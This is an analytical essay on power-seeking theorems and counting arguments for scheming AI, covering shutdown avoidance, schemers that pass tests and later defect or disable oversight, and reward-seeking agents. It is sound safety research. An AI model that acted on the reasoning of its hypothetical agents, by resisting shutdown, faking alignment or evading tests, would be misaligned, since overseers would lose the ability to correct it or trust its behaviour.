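POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there. E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite for very patient agents.

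Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can move to either of two others and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With *n* states to choose from, POWER is n/(n + 1).

A state's POWER depends on the distribution over rewards. If we were certain that the agent got reward only from shutdown, the shutdown state would have the highest POWER. To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues compare *permutations*, which assign the same rewards to the states in a different order. For example, an agent might be able to either shut down or continue to state A or state B, with rewards of 5, 2 and 1 assigned to the three states. There are six ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the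 5 in two of these, and in the other four a patient agent does better by continuing. The same holds for any three different rewards. When Turner and colleagues write that "most reward functions" favour an action, they mean that for every starting set of rewards, more permutations favour that action than favour the alternative.

Their theorems generalise the example. If the options one action opens include a relabelled copy of the options another opens, and the agent can't reach either set some other way, then the first action is optimal for at least as many permuted reward functions as the second. Shutdown is often a single state with no exit, while other actions lead to several states, so the comparison tends to favour staying on. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli showed that more copies strengthen the tendency. In one small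 example, the extra copies raised the guaranteed share of permuted reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown from a half to three-quarters. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

The strength of the tendency also depends on the agent's patience. For example, an agent might be able to either shut down at once or enter a corridor leading to nine other states, where it can stay in any one forever. The rewards of all the states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. For an extremely patient agent, only the reward of its final state matters. Each of the ten possible final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best for 10% of goals. An agent with γ = 0 cares only about the next step, so it compares shutdown with the corridor alone, and shutdown is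 best for 50% of goals.

The comparison of permutations gives a count, which we can treat as a probability only if we assume that all ways of assigning rewards to states are equally likely. This assumption is the principle of indifference again, applied to goals.

### Random utility functions

Turner and colleagues' theorems also assume that an agent adds up rewards over time. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney drops this assumption. His agents have a *utility function*, which gives each final outcome a number from 0 to 1, and they choose the option with the highest expected utility.

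Tarsney argues that ignorance of an agent's goals justifies three assumptions about the probability distribution over its possible utility functions. The distribution is *symmetric*, meaning that swapping the utilities of different outcomes doesn't change a utility function's probability. It is *regular*, meaning that it assigns some probability to every region, however small, of the space of utility functions. It also assigns zero probability to valuing all outcomes equally, because an agent that did so would have no goals.

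Tarsney defines power in terms of *lotteries*, the probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. An agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries, and he considers four meanings of "larger". In the table, position A *surrounds* position B if an agent at A could choose any lottery available at B and could also shift a little probability from any outcome to any other.

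| Position A gives more power than position B if | An agent with random goals chooses A |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | More often than B |
| A surrounds B | With probability 1 |
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others, once we relabel the outcomes | At least as often as B |
| A surrounds B once we relabel the outcomes | More often than B |

Survival fits the first row, with some idealisation, because a dead agent can't affect anything and a living agent can get the same result by doing nothing. If money, energy and computing power help with every goal, they roughly fit the second row, and an agent would accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get them.

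Few real choices fit either of these rows, because most actions close off something that the alternatives leave open. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what agents with random goals will do.

His proof works for any number of outcomes above two; this example uses ten. In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other nine with a probability of 1/9 each. In position B, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, which leaves the others with 1/12 each. An easily pleased agent gives nine outcomes a utility of 1 and the tenth a utility of 0. Its expected utility is 1 at A, where it rules out the bad outcome, and 11/12 at B. A hard-to-please agent gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. Its expected utility is 1/9 at A and 1/4 at B.

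Nearly all random agents choose A if nearly all of them find many outcomes acceptable, and B if nearly all find few acceptable. Both assumptions are consistent with symmetry and regularity. So someone who is neutral about *which* outcomes an agent likes still has to decide how many it is likely to find acceptable, and ignorance of its goals doesn't determine the answer.

The results are more informative when an agent has a chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent wants, no position has a higher expected utility than absolute power, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence would be more useful for predicting the behavior of an AI with a good chance of such power than that of an AI in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and gains less.

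Whether the agent tries to seize power still depends on what it expects to get if it doesn't try. If success has a utility of 1 and failure has a utility of 0, an agent that expects 0.95 without trying will try only if its chance of success is above 95%, while one that expects 0.05 will try if the chance is above 5%.

### Gallow's three biases

Gallow also grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are random. His agent assigns a value to each *world*, a complete way things might turn out. He assumes that the expected value is the same for every world, that values above and below this average are equally likely, and that we can't learn anything about one world's value from another's (*independence*). Tarsney does not assume independence.

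Gallow proves that in a single decision between two actions, each action is equally likely to be the better one, whatever the actions are. With three or more actions, some can be more likely than others to be best.

His first bias is towards actions that leave less to chance. An action that certainly leads to one world is as good or as bad as that world. An action that might lead to any of thousands of worlds has an expected value close to the average, because good and bad worlds largely cancel out. If there are two actions of the certain kind and one of the uncertain kind, the uncertain one is best only when both of the others turn out below average. The probability of that is 1/4, which leaves 3/8 for each of the certain actions. (Gallow's general result assumes that the values follow a normal distribution.)

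The second bias is towards the agent keeping its current desires. Suppose the agent will later choose between *a* and *b*. If it changes its desires now, it will choose *a*, and if it keeps them, it will get whichever it currently prefers. It may also care about whether its desires change. It therefore compares one world, in which it has new desires and *a*, with the better of two worlds in which it has its old desires. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

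The third bias is towards actions that leave more choices for later. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and taking one ends the game. It takes the first prize only if it prefers that prize to the other nine. If its goals are random, the probability of that is 10%, so it waits with a probability of 90%.

Gallow argues that none of this amounts to a tendency to seek survival or resources. In one of his examples, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it but otherwise leads to the same choice again. More plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires is much more likely to play. He also doubts that the biases favour exterminating humanity, because people's response to an attack would be hard to predict, which leaves more to chance, and a world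 without other agents might offer fewer choices.

The roulette example depends on treating "alive after one round" and "alive after two rounds" as worlds with unrelated values. An agent that wanted to stay alive in order to do something else would take the safe option immediately. Gallow defends such fine distinctions because real agents can care about how they reach an outcome as well as the outcome itself. But these distinctions explain much of the difference between his conclusions and Tarsney's. If every action leads to its own separate worlds, a living agent can never get exactly what a dead one would have got, so the first row of Tarsney's table never applies.

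Readers of a draft of Gallow's paper raised further objections. One pointed out that Gallow's even odds apply to a comparison of two complete plans, while instrumental convergence concerns the first step. An agent might make a million small changes to the world, or spend its first step on better technology and then make 999,999 larger changes. A given plan of one kind may be as likely as not to be better than a given plan of the other, yet nearly all of the best plans may begin with technology.

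The objection is sound, and the prize game has the same structure. In any pair of prizes, each is equally likely to be the better one, but the agent still waits nine times out of ten. Gallow replied that two biases work in opposite directions in the reader's scenario, because plans that begin with technology are more numerous but leave more to chance, and that he had no idea which would be stronger. The reader then proposed a version with no uncertainty and the same number of actions throughout. Neither bias would apply in that version, and better technology would matter only because it allows larger changes.

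Other readers rejected the independence assumption because an agent will usually value similar worlds similarly. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, will value two worlds about equally if each contains a million of them. Gallow asked his critics which distribution he should use instead. This is a fair request, because anyone who claims that "most goals" favour seeking power also needs a distribution over goals.

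### Dreamland

One of Thorstad's objections to the theorems shows how much can depend on independence. He replaces the shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

If we replace shutdown in the earlier example with a Dreamland of 90 states, the patient agent can settle in any of 99 states. The best state is in Dreamland for 90/99 of goals, or about 91%. By Turner and colleagues' definition, the agent also has more power in Dreamland (POWER 90/91) than in the corridor to the other nine states (9/10).

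Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. Defenders of the theorems could accept the result, but then teaching agents about Dreamland would be an easy remedy for the danger. Or they could reply that any sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but he thinks it means giving up the counting that made shutdown look unattractive. The table gives the figures for four combinations of assumptions.

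| Harmless region | Nine other states | Goals for which the harmless region is best |
|---|---|---|
| One shutdown state | Independent values | 10% |
| 90 states with independent values | Independent values | 91% |
| 90 states with the same value | Independent values | 10% |
| One shutdown state | All have the same value | 50% |

A defender can reasonably choose the third row. People build agents to do things in the world, so the agents' goals will probably distinguish between different states of the world but not between different ways of counting sheep. This reply seems to rescue a weaker version of the argument, but it relies on knowledge of what agents are likely to care about. The defender then has to apply the same knowledge to the nine other states. If all nine are ways of failing at the agent's task, the agent may be indifferent among them, and the fourth row applies.

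### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

Even if most goals favour avoiding shutdown, it doesn't follow that most favour taking control from humans. The argument from power-seeking, which Joseph Carlsmith has set out in six premises, requires what Thorstad calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Resistance to shutdown doesn't show that an agent would try to take control. It matters later in the argument, as a reply to the suggestion that people could switch off an agent that was trying to do so.

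Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. They count an agent as seeking power whenever it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to save the whales.

One agent's power does not always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and are so deferential that they would accept anything one of them proposed. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. He thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. A defender of the argument can answer that random goals make this the normal case, since an agent whose goals are unrelated to ours will seldom want what we want. I think this is the best available reply, but it leaves open how far the agent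 would go and makes the conclusion depend even more heavily on the goals being random.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that we can learn little about any given agent from facts about permuted goals. An agent might value shutdown at 3 and no other state above 2. Most ways of swapping these values among states would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. One could reply that it was lucky to get them and that similar agents probably wouldn't get them. Thorstad doubts this, at least for agents with a reasonable ability to learn values from reasonably good training.

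He compares the agent with himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and swapping these numbers would make him a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of permutations in which he commits a crime, but it barely raises the chance that he actually has such values. He argues that AI systems can also learn morality, and reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused when he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This is weak evidence about its motives, since a schemer would refuse too.

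The analogy shows that the number of bad options is a poor guide to the probability of bad values, but not that training an AI resembles bringing up a child closely enough to produce good ones. We need evidence about training to show that, and defenders have made some progress there. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a 2023 argument by Krakovna and Kramar that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation if it learns one of the goals compatible with its training. Their approach improves on drawing from all possible goals because it excludes those that training rules out, but it still requires probabilities for the goals that remain.

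*The Veto Variable* also repeats a warning from Turner, the lead author of the original theorems, that trained agents do not generally optimise the reward they were trained on. It leaves open whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

### What a random-goal prior can show

The theorems show that an AI can have reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, which removes one common reason for comfort. In the example with ten end states, nobody gave the agent a preference for staying on, yet staying on was the better choice under 90% of its possible goals. A developer who wants a patient agent with varied options to accept shutdown therefore can't rely on chance to produce that result.

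The theorems give a person estimating risk at most a conditional probability. The company with the coding agent might think there is a 5% chance that training will leave the agent's goals effectively random as far as shutdown is concerned. If 90% of random goals would give an agent a reason to resist shutdown, this possibility adds 4.5 percentage points to the company's estimate that the agent would have such a reason. A company that put the chance of random goals at 50% would add 45 points. The theorems provide no reason to prefer either company's figure, and Tarsney says explicitly that he has given no argument that real agents' goals will be close to random.

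One reader of Gallow's draft thought that the idea of a random goal was arbitrary, and that the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one the actual training procedure produces. This is hard to dispute as an ideal, but nobody can yet calculate that distribution for a system that doesn't exist, so counts of possible goals still substitute for it.

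## Counting arguments for deceptive agents

Counting every possible goal ignores training, which makes agents with most of those goals unlikely. A fairer count would include only the goals that lead an agent to score well in training. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines an argument, based on this narrower count, that we should still expect training to produce a schemer. He estimates a chance of about 25% that training will produce a schemer if the agent pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than a human, and he bases much of this estimate on a similar argument.

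### Carlsmith's premises

Suppose training rewards an agent for collecting gold coins during an *episode*, roughly the period whose results determine the reward. Carlsmith considers four kinds of agent that would score well. One wants gold coins, as its developers intended. Another wants round gold objects and has never met any that weren't coins. A third wants the reward itself. The fourth is a schemer, whose real goal lies beyond the episode.

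The counting argument has four steps:

1. An agent that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well, such as gold coins, something that almost always coincides with them, or reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. It might want as many paperclips as possible over all time, or staples, or happiness, and each of these gives it a reason to score well now.
3. So there are more possible schemers that score well than non-schemers that do.
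4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The second step assumes that scheming is a good strategy. The agent must expect that scoring well will protect its goals from further training, and that it will later have enough power to make the wait worthwhile. Carlsmith doubts that this holds for every long-term goal. Training might keep altering the agent's goals however well it scores, and an agent with modest ambitions might do better by pursuing them at once. If he is right, fewer goals favour scheming, though the number could still be very large.

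Even if the argument fails, the agent may still be misaligned. The agent that wants round gold objects isn't a schemer, but it will pursue gold buttons, which its developers didn't intend.

### The strict version

Carlsmith calls the inference from the third step to the fourth the *strict counting argument*. To see what it assumes, let N be the number of goals in a class that lead to high scores, and let p be the average probability that training produces a particular one of them. Then

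P(schemer) / P(non-schemer) = (N_schemer / N_non-schemer) × (p_schemer / p_non-schemer)

The premises concern only N. The conclusion follows if every goal has the same p, which is the principle of indifference applied to individual goals. It also follows if schemers' goals are somewhat less probable on average, as long as their number makes up for it. (Carlsmith adds that "number" is a loose term here, because the possible goals may be infinite and would then need a measure.)

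He compares the difficulty to guessing what Bob ate at a restaurant in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob picked a restaurant at random, the odds are ten to one that he ate Chinese food. If he much prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters. If we know nothing about his tastes, we may be tempted to divide probability equally between cuisines rather than between restaurants. Training might likewise favour one class of agent as a whole, in which case the number of goals in each class would be a poor guide to which class training produces.

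Carlsmith also warns that active selection can find a non-schemer even when schemers vastly outnumber the alternatives. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal that scores well. If each small update to the network's weights rules out at least half of the remaining goals, a hundred extra updates could be enough to find a non-schemer, and a large training run may have more than a million. Engineers similarly manage to build cars even though most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments to the creationist claim that evolution could never have found working proteins because almost all possible proteins are useless.

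The comparison is a fair criticism of ignoring selection, but selection makes schemers less likely only if it favours non-schemers. Evolution could find working proteins because organisms with useless ones died. A hundred training steps reduce the odds of a schemer by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ only if each step favours non-schemers by two to one. If schemers score just as well as the others, even a million steps will not change the odds, just as a hundred uninformative tests did not change the company's probabilities.

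Carlsmith suggests two possible sources of pressure against schemers. Before an agent understands that it is in training, a long-term goal will sometimes lead it to sacrifice reward, and training will penalise this. Later, a schemer has to spend some of its thinking on when to behave and when to defect, which leaves less for the task. He thinks the second effect could be too small to matter.

### The hazy version

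Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the *hazy counting argument*. There seem to be many ways a model could become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial probability unless someone explains why training wouldn't produce one. The number of ways still matters a little. For example, an agent might also score well because it wants the staff who built it to get raises, but Carlsmith wouldn't give this significant probability without a special reason.

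He admits that this is unprincipled, and he would like to see it broken into parts that people can examine separately. One possibility is to treat the strict argument's assumption as a hypothesis about training. For example, we might give a probability of 20% to training being roughly neutral between the goals that score well, in which case a schemer is almost certain. If we put the chance of a schemer at 5% otherwise, the total is

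0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24

These inputs are invented, but they show how someone could think the strict argument is probably wrong and still end up near Carlsmith's 25%. If the probability of neutral training drops to 1%, the total drops to about 6%, and most of that comes from the 5%, which wasn't based on counting goals.

Carlsmith also worries that his intuition that scheming deserves substantial probability may come partly from how much the people around him discuss it. If so, his estimate is affected by which hypotheses people choose to discuss, and the number of goals is not the real reason for it.

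### A parallel argument about memorisation

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, try to refute both versions by applying the same reasoning to a question with a known answer. A network *overfits* when it memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A network that does well on new examples must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can give any answers outside its training set. There are therefore more ways to overfit, so the counting argument implies that training should produce networks that overfit.

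Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers, each between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. The network trains on 992 problems, and the number of functions that get all 992 right has about 430 million digits. Only a tiny share of these functions also get more than half of the other problems right. Belrose and Pope found that this share was too small for standard software to compute. (A rough calculation gives one in 10 to the power of 185 million.) Real networks still learn to add, and wider networks, which can represent more functions, usually do better on new problems.

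Networks can represent the bad functions. Researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training could also produce such networks, but it doesn't. In the formula, the difference in p is large enough to outweigh an enormous difference in N.

Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, drew a similar conclusion in a memo he wrote after seeing a draft of the post. He thinks that counting functions is a mistake because what matters is how much of the space of possible network weights leads to scheming, which is much harder to work out. He says that two of his own published papers made irrelevant counting arguments. But he limits his claim to models that learn to predict text and then receive light training from human feedback, and he excludes systems that developers train to be autonomous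 agents. The company's coding agent is such a system, so the memo offers the company less reassurance than it might seem to.

### Whether the parallel holds

Carlsmith replied that it would have been reasonable to give overfitting substantial probability before anyone had evidence about it. He extended the story of Bob so that the town also has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and we learn that Bob spent his free time playing golf. Counting the cinemas would have led us to expect that he went to the cinema, but Carlsmith doesn't think this mistake should make us confident that Bob avoided the Chinese restaurants.

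This seems right but incomplete. The golf also suggests that Bob follows his tastes, which should lower the probability that he chose his restaurant at random, though he may still like Chinese food. Similarly, the evidence about overfitting doesn't show which goals training favours, but it lowers the probability that training is neutral between them, and so weakens the part of the estimate that came from the count.

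Carlsmith also asked what Belrose and Pope would use in place of indifference. If one of the thousand people in a town is a murderer and we know nothing else, most of us would give each resident a low and roughly equal probability of being the murderer. Anyone who accepts this reasoning but rejects any similar treatment of schemers would have to explain the difference, and he didn't find an explanation in their post.

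Other readers objected that networks avoid overfitting partly because people worked on the problem. Early attempts at training networks presumably went wrong, and researchers found methods that worked. Nobody yet knows which methods prevent scheming, so a fair comparison would be with networks from before researchers found those methods. Another reader observed that when a network generalises badly, developers can often guess what is missing from its data, add it, and try again. Deliberate work probably doesn't explain everything, since nobody had to arrange for wider networks to generalise better. But the objection identifies an important difference, which is that developers can detect overfitting by testing a network on new examples. A schemer would do well on those examples too, so the test wouldn't show that a remedy had failed.

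### Counting networks instead of functions

Several critics said that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's weights instead of functions. Many settings can produce the same function, and simple functions have more of them. One reader gave the example of a network that can store one megabyte, or eight million bits. If memorising the training data takes half of this, the other four million bits can have any values, which gives 2^4,000,000 networks that memorise. If a general rule takes only 10,000 bits, the remaining 7,990,000 are free, and networks that use the rule outnumber those that memorise by a factor of 2^3,990,000. Counting networks therefore predicts that training will find the rule, as it does in practice.

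This avoids the parallel with overfitting, but it turns the count into a description-length prior, since each bit saved doubles the number of networks. To apply it to schemers, we need to know whether a schemer takes fewer bits to specify than an agent with the intended goals. One of the critics argued that it probably does, because a specification that leaves the goal open is shorter than one that sets it to "helpfulness", and whatever random goal results will be good enough for a schemer.

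Carlsmith gives a reason to think that a schemer's simpler goal saves few bits. Any capable model already has to represent the intended goal to understand its training, so it only needs extra bits to point to that goal. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, pointing to one of them takes no more than 50 bits on average. A schemer also needs some machinery to connect its distant goal to good behaviour now. If the simpler goal saves the full 50 bits, schemers outnumber non-schemers by a factor of 2³⁰ when that machinery takes 20 bits, and non-schemers outnumber schemers by the same factor when it takes 80.

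The critic who defended counting replied that anyone who asks what a very capable AI will want has already assumed that it can plan and deceive, so the bits needed for those abilities don't count against schemers in particular. Only the extra bits needed to use those abilities in training would count. This is a good point, but nobody has measured how many extra bits are needed, and a difference of a few dozen can reverse the conclusion, even in a network with a trillion parameters.

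The notes *How likely are malign priors over objectives* set out what a successful argument would need. They assume that we can describe an advanced AI as an agent pursuing some objective, and that we can predict the objective by starting from a prior and updating it on how well each candidate would score in training. The prior is *malign* if the objectives for which deception and disastrous actions would be useful have high total probability. A long list of dangerous objectives therefore isn't enough, because their combined probability may still be low. The notes review several well-known arguments for a malign prior and find none of them conclusive. One weakness they identify is that "generalise" is ambiguous. It can mean that an agent does the same thing in a new setting, or that its goal expands from one task to the whole future. We can't infer the second from the first, because an agent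 whose goal expands has begun to do something different.

### Huemer's restriction and the attack on inner goals

Belrose and Pope think both counts go wrong by relying on the principle of indifference. They point out that dice land on each face equally often because people make them to do so. If we applied the principle to the angles at which a falling die might come to rest, we would predict that dice often balance on a corner. They also cite Bertrand's chords, and note that most philosophers reject the principle because of such cases.

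However, Michael Huemer keeps a limited form of the principle of indifference that could be a problem for their reply. He holds that when one quantity explains another, we should apply indifference only to the first. In the earlier example of an agent that misses its target by *b* and does harm of *b*², the miss explains the harm, so we would treat all values of *b* as equally likely and derive the probabilities of harm from them.

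Huemer's rule matters because the argument about schemers relies on counting goals, while the argument about overfitting relies on counting functions, which are lists of what a network would do with each input. If an agent's goals explain its behaviour, the rule allows us to count goals but not behaviours. The argument about schemers could then succeed even though the one about overfitting fails.

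Belrose and Pope therefore argue against *goal realism*, their name for the view that goals explain behaviour in this way. Some writers picture an AI as having a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. Belrose and Pope answer that this would be wasteful, because the engine would have to retain information useful for every possible goal. They prefer *goal reductionism*, the view that an AI learns many context-dependent habits and that we talk of goals to summarise the resulting behaviour.

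Belrose and Pope add that even an AI with an explicit internal objective might not pursue it broadly. They imagine a hospital system that uses a language model to generate surgical plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice suit, and chooses the one with the lowest score. If it considers enough plans, it will find ones that exploit quirks in the scoring, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. It won't start blackmailing the hospital to cancel all surgery, because the scorer learned from past medical plans, and nothing in that training would lead it to give blackmail an extreme score. The example shows that a system can choose plans by an internal score without its overall behaviour being aimed at optimising that score. It is less convincing about agents that predict the consequences of their own actions in detail, and Belrose and Pope accept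 that real internal search would probably work differently.

Carlsmith answered that goals seem to explain human behaviour well enough. For example, a person buys a ticket to New York because they want to be there and see how the ticket will help. Belrose and Pope later said that they hadn't meant to deny that some AIs will have goals in this sense. They had included the discussion as a fallback for readers who still accepted a limited principle of indifference.

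Huemer's rule may not help the counting argument much. Even if goals explain behaviour, training explains the goals. By the same rule, indifference would then apply to the network's initial weights, if anywhere, and we would still need to know which weights lead to which goals. Goal reductionism doesn't settle the question of risk. An agent that behaves well while people can correct it and seizes control when they can't is equally dangerous whether its conduct comes from an inner goal or a set of habits.

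### Rare goals and common legs

The dispute resumed in May 2026, when a writer on an online forum compared counting arguments to map projections. A future AI will be complicated, and counting its possible goals requires reducing it to a simpler picture in which goals are the main feature. Such a picture can badly distort how much of the space of possible minds each kind of mind takes up, just as the Mercator projection makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

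A commenter replied that how we picture the space of possible AIs hardly matters, because friendly goals are rare in almost every version. Of all the possible settings of the weights in a huge network, he argued, some would produce a superintelligent AI, but only a tiny share of those AIs would be friendly. He said friendliness would be common only if we built a lot of very specific information into the probability distribution.

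The writer called this a counting argument about counting arguments. Of all the possible genomes that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs. Most would produce blobs of brain or other thinking tissue. Yet evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs, where a count of genomes would predict almost none. The writer thinks we don't know how hard it is to set up a process that makes "don't kill us" similarly common.

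The comparison shows that an outcome can be rare among the possibilities without being unlikely to occur. But it gives no reason to expect friendliness. Legs helped animals survive and reproduce, whereas we don't know that friendliness helps an agent score well in training any more than a convincing imitation of it does. Developers do supply the very specific information that the commenter mentioned, through human writing, chosen examples and rewards, but it may not produce the right motives.

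The two disagreed less than it first appeared. The commenter illustrated his view with figures he said he had made up on the spot: a random superintelligent network has one chance in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ of being friendly, initial training on human data raises this to perhaps 20%, and later training raises it to perhaps 50%. He said nearly all the work lies in finding out how training changes the distribution. The writer agreed that counts provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers train these systems. If training can move a probability from one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ to one in five, the initial count is almost no evidence of what the probability will be after training.

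### What remains for the estimate

The strict argument fails because it assumes that all goals that score well are about equally likely, and nobody has given a good reason to believe this. The version that counts networks is coherent, but we can't yet use it to calculate a number or even to tell which side it favours. Only the hazy argument holds up, and it gives a reason not to dismiss scheming.

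That still casts doubt on Belrose and Pope's conclusion that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Moving from Carlsmith's 25% to 0.1% requires evidence about 333 times as likely if the agent isn't a schemer as if it is. Refuting a bad argument for scheming doesn't supply such evidence. Belrose and Pope mention some reasons to think that training disfavours schemers. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a chance to escape. But they give these reasons very briefly, and their figure depends on them.

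One commenter went further and took the weakness of the counting arguments as slight evidence against scheming, arguing that capable people would have found better arguments by now if the danger were real. This assumes we know how good the arguments for a real danger would be at this stage, which seems hard to judge when the systems don't exist.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also treats the matter as open. It lists several conditions for deceptive agents and expresses the most uncertainty about whether training will produce undesirable long-term goals. Counting such goals can't remove that uncertainty, because several goals may fit the same rewards, and which one the agent acquires depends on the tendencies of the training process.

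The company can use the hazy argument as a reason to keep its prior for a schemer well above 0.1%, but not to choose between 3% and 30%. Carlsmith's 25% applies only to agents that are already coherent, capable and aware of their situation. If the company thinks there is a 40% chance that its coding agent meets those conditions, and no chance of scheming otherwise, his figure gives a prior of 0.10. This is the same number the company started with, and it still rests mostly on one person's judgement about what training favours.

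## Using knowledge of how AI systems are trained

The company could use an explicit model of training, with measurements as inputs, instead of relying on one person's judgement. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published such a model, the *behavioural selection model*, in December 2025. It predicts that an AI will tend to end up with internal patterns that made it act in ways that led training to keep those patterns.

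### How the behavioural selection model works

The basic unit of the model is a *cognitive pattern*, which is any computation inside an AI that influences its actions. Examples include a wish for reward and a habit of reading the tests before writing code. As reinforcement learning rewards some actions and not others, the patterns that produce them gain or lose influence.

To predict which patterns gain, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each event to the events it helps to cause. A simplified graph for the company's coding agent would be:

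action → code passes the tests → high score → training strengthens the pattern → pattern influences the released agent → long-term power

A pattern is likely to influence the released agent if the actions it causes in training help bring about that influence. Three kinds of pattern do this especially well.

| Kind of pattern | What it aims at for its own sake | Likely behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|
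| Fitness-seeker | Influence after training, or something that leads closely to it, such as reward | Looks for new ways to get reward or stay in use |
| Schemer | Almost any long-term goal, with influence after training as a means to it | Tries to gain power, for example by disabling oversight |
| Kludge | Several smaller things that go with high scores, such as passing certain tests and flattering the user | Repeats its habits, and is unlikely to pursue strategies unlike any in training |

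The company's reward-seeker is a fitness-seeker. Flaws in the scorer, such as the faulty test cases in the earlier example, are a reason to shift probability from the intended goals to these three, regardless of how many other goals there are.

A perfect fitness-seeker, a perfect schemer and a perfect kludge would all do the same things in training, so selection can't favor one over the others. Which one results then depends on how readily training arrives at each, which is the model's *implicit prior*. This prior depends on factors such as how simple a pattern is for the network to represent and what earlier training has built.

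The claim that all three behave identically assumes that one way of behaving scores higher than every other. If two strategies score equally well, agents with different motives might choose differently, and the choice could give a developer some evidence about their motives. Training also stops before it has removed every inferior pattern, so a real agent may retain patterns that count as unfit under the model.

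Critics note that the model ignores many of the specific ways motives can arise. It also leaves out reflection, a limitation acknowledged in its follow-up. According to the follow-up, much of human motivation comes from culture rather than from selection among our distant ancestors, and AI motives will probably change in a similar way after release, once agents have better memory, communicate more and can influence their own learning. If so, even a perfect model of training would describe an agent's motives only at release.

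### Combining a count with tests

We can use the model to correct a count of possible goals. Suppose there are 1,000 unintended goals for every intended one, and training is equally likely to produce any of these goals. The agent then passes ten independent tests. An agent with the intended goal would pass every test, while each test rules out half of the remaining unintended goals. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, the odds against the intended goal fall from 1,000:1 to about 1:1.

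But suppose that 1% of the unintended goals pass every test, perhaps because they belong to schemers that behave as intended when they detect a test. Then ten of the original 1,000 remain no matter how many tests are run, and the odds against the intended goal never fall below 10 to 1.

| Number of tests | Odds against the intended goal if each test halves all unintended goals | Odds if 1% of unintended goals pass every test |
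|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 5 | 31 to 1 | 41 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.98 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.001 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

More tests of the same kind won't help with the last 1%, but a new kind of test that caught nine of the ten survivors would bring the odds to about even.

The tests also have to be independent. If all ten check for the same fault, a goal that passes one will pass the rest, and the odds stay at 500 to 1. A flawed test can also rule out the intended goal. If the intended goal has a 90% chance of passing each test, it has a 35% chance of passing all ten, and the even odds in the first case become nearly 3 to 1 against it.

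For *n* tests that the intended goal always passes, the general formula is

odds against the intended goal = N × r × [f + (1 − f) / 2ⁿ]

N is the number of unintended goals for each intended one, and f is the share of those unintended goals that pass every test. The third factor, r, is how readily training reaches a typical unintended goal compared with the intended one, so it represents the implicit prior. The example set r to 1. If training reached the intended goal 100 times as readily as a typical unintended one, r would be 0.01, and the lowest possible odds would be 0.1 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. If it reached unintended goals 100 times as readily, the lowest possible odds would be 1,000 to 1. Misjudging r by some factor therefore changes the odds as much as misjudging N by the same factor.

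### Simplicity bias in small networks

Nobody has measured r for the goals of an advanced agent, but researchers have measured how readily very small networks arrive at different functions, which is similar.

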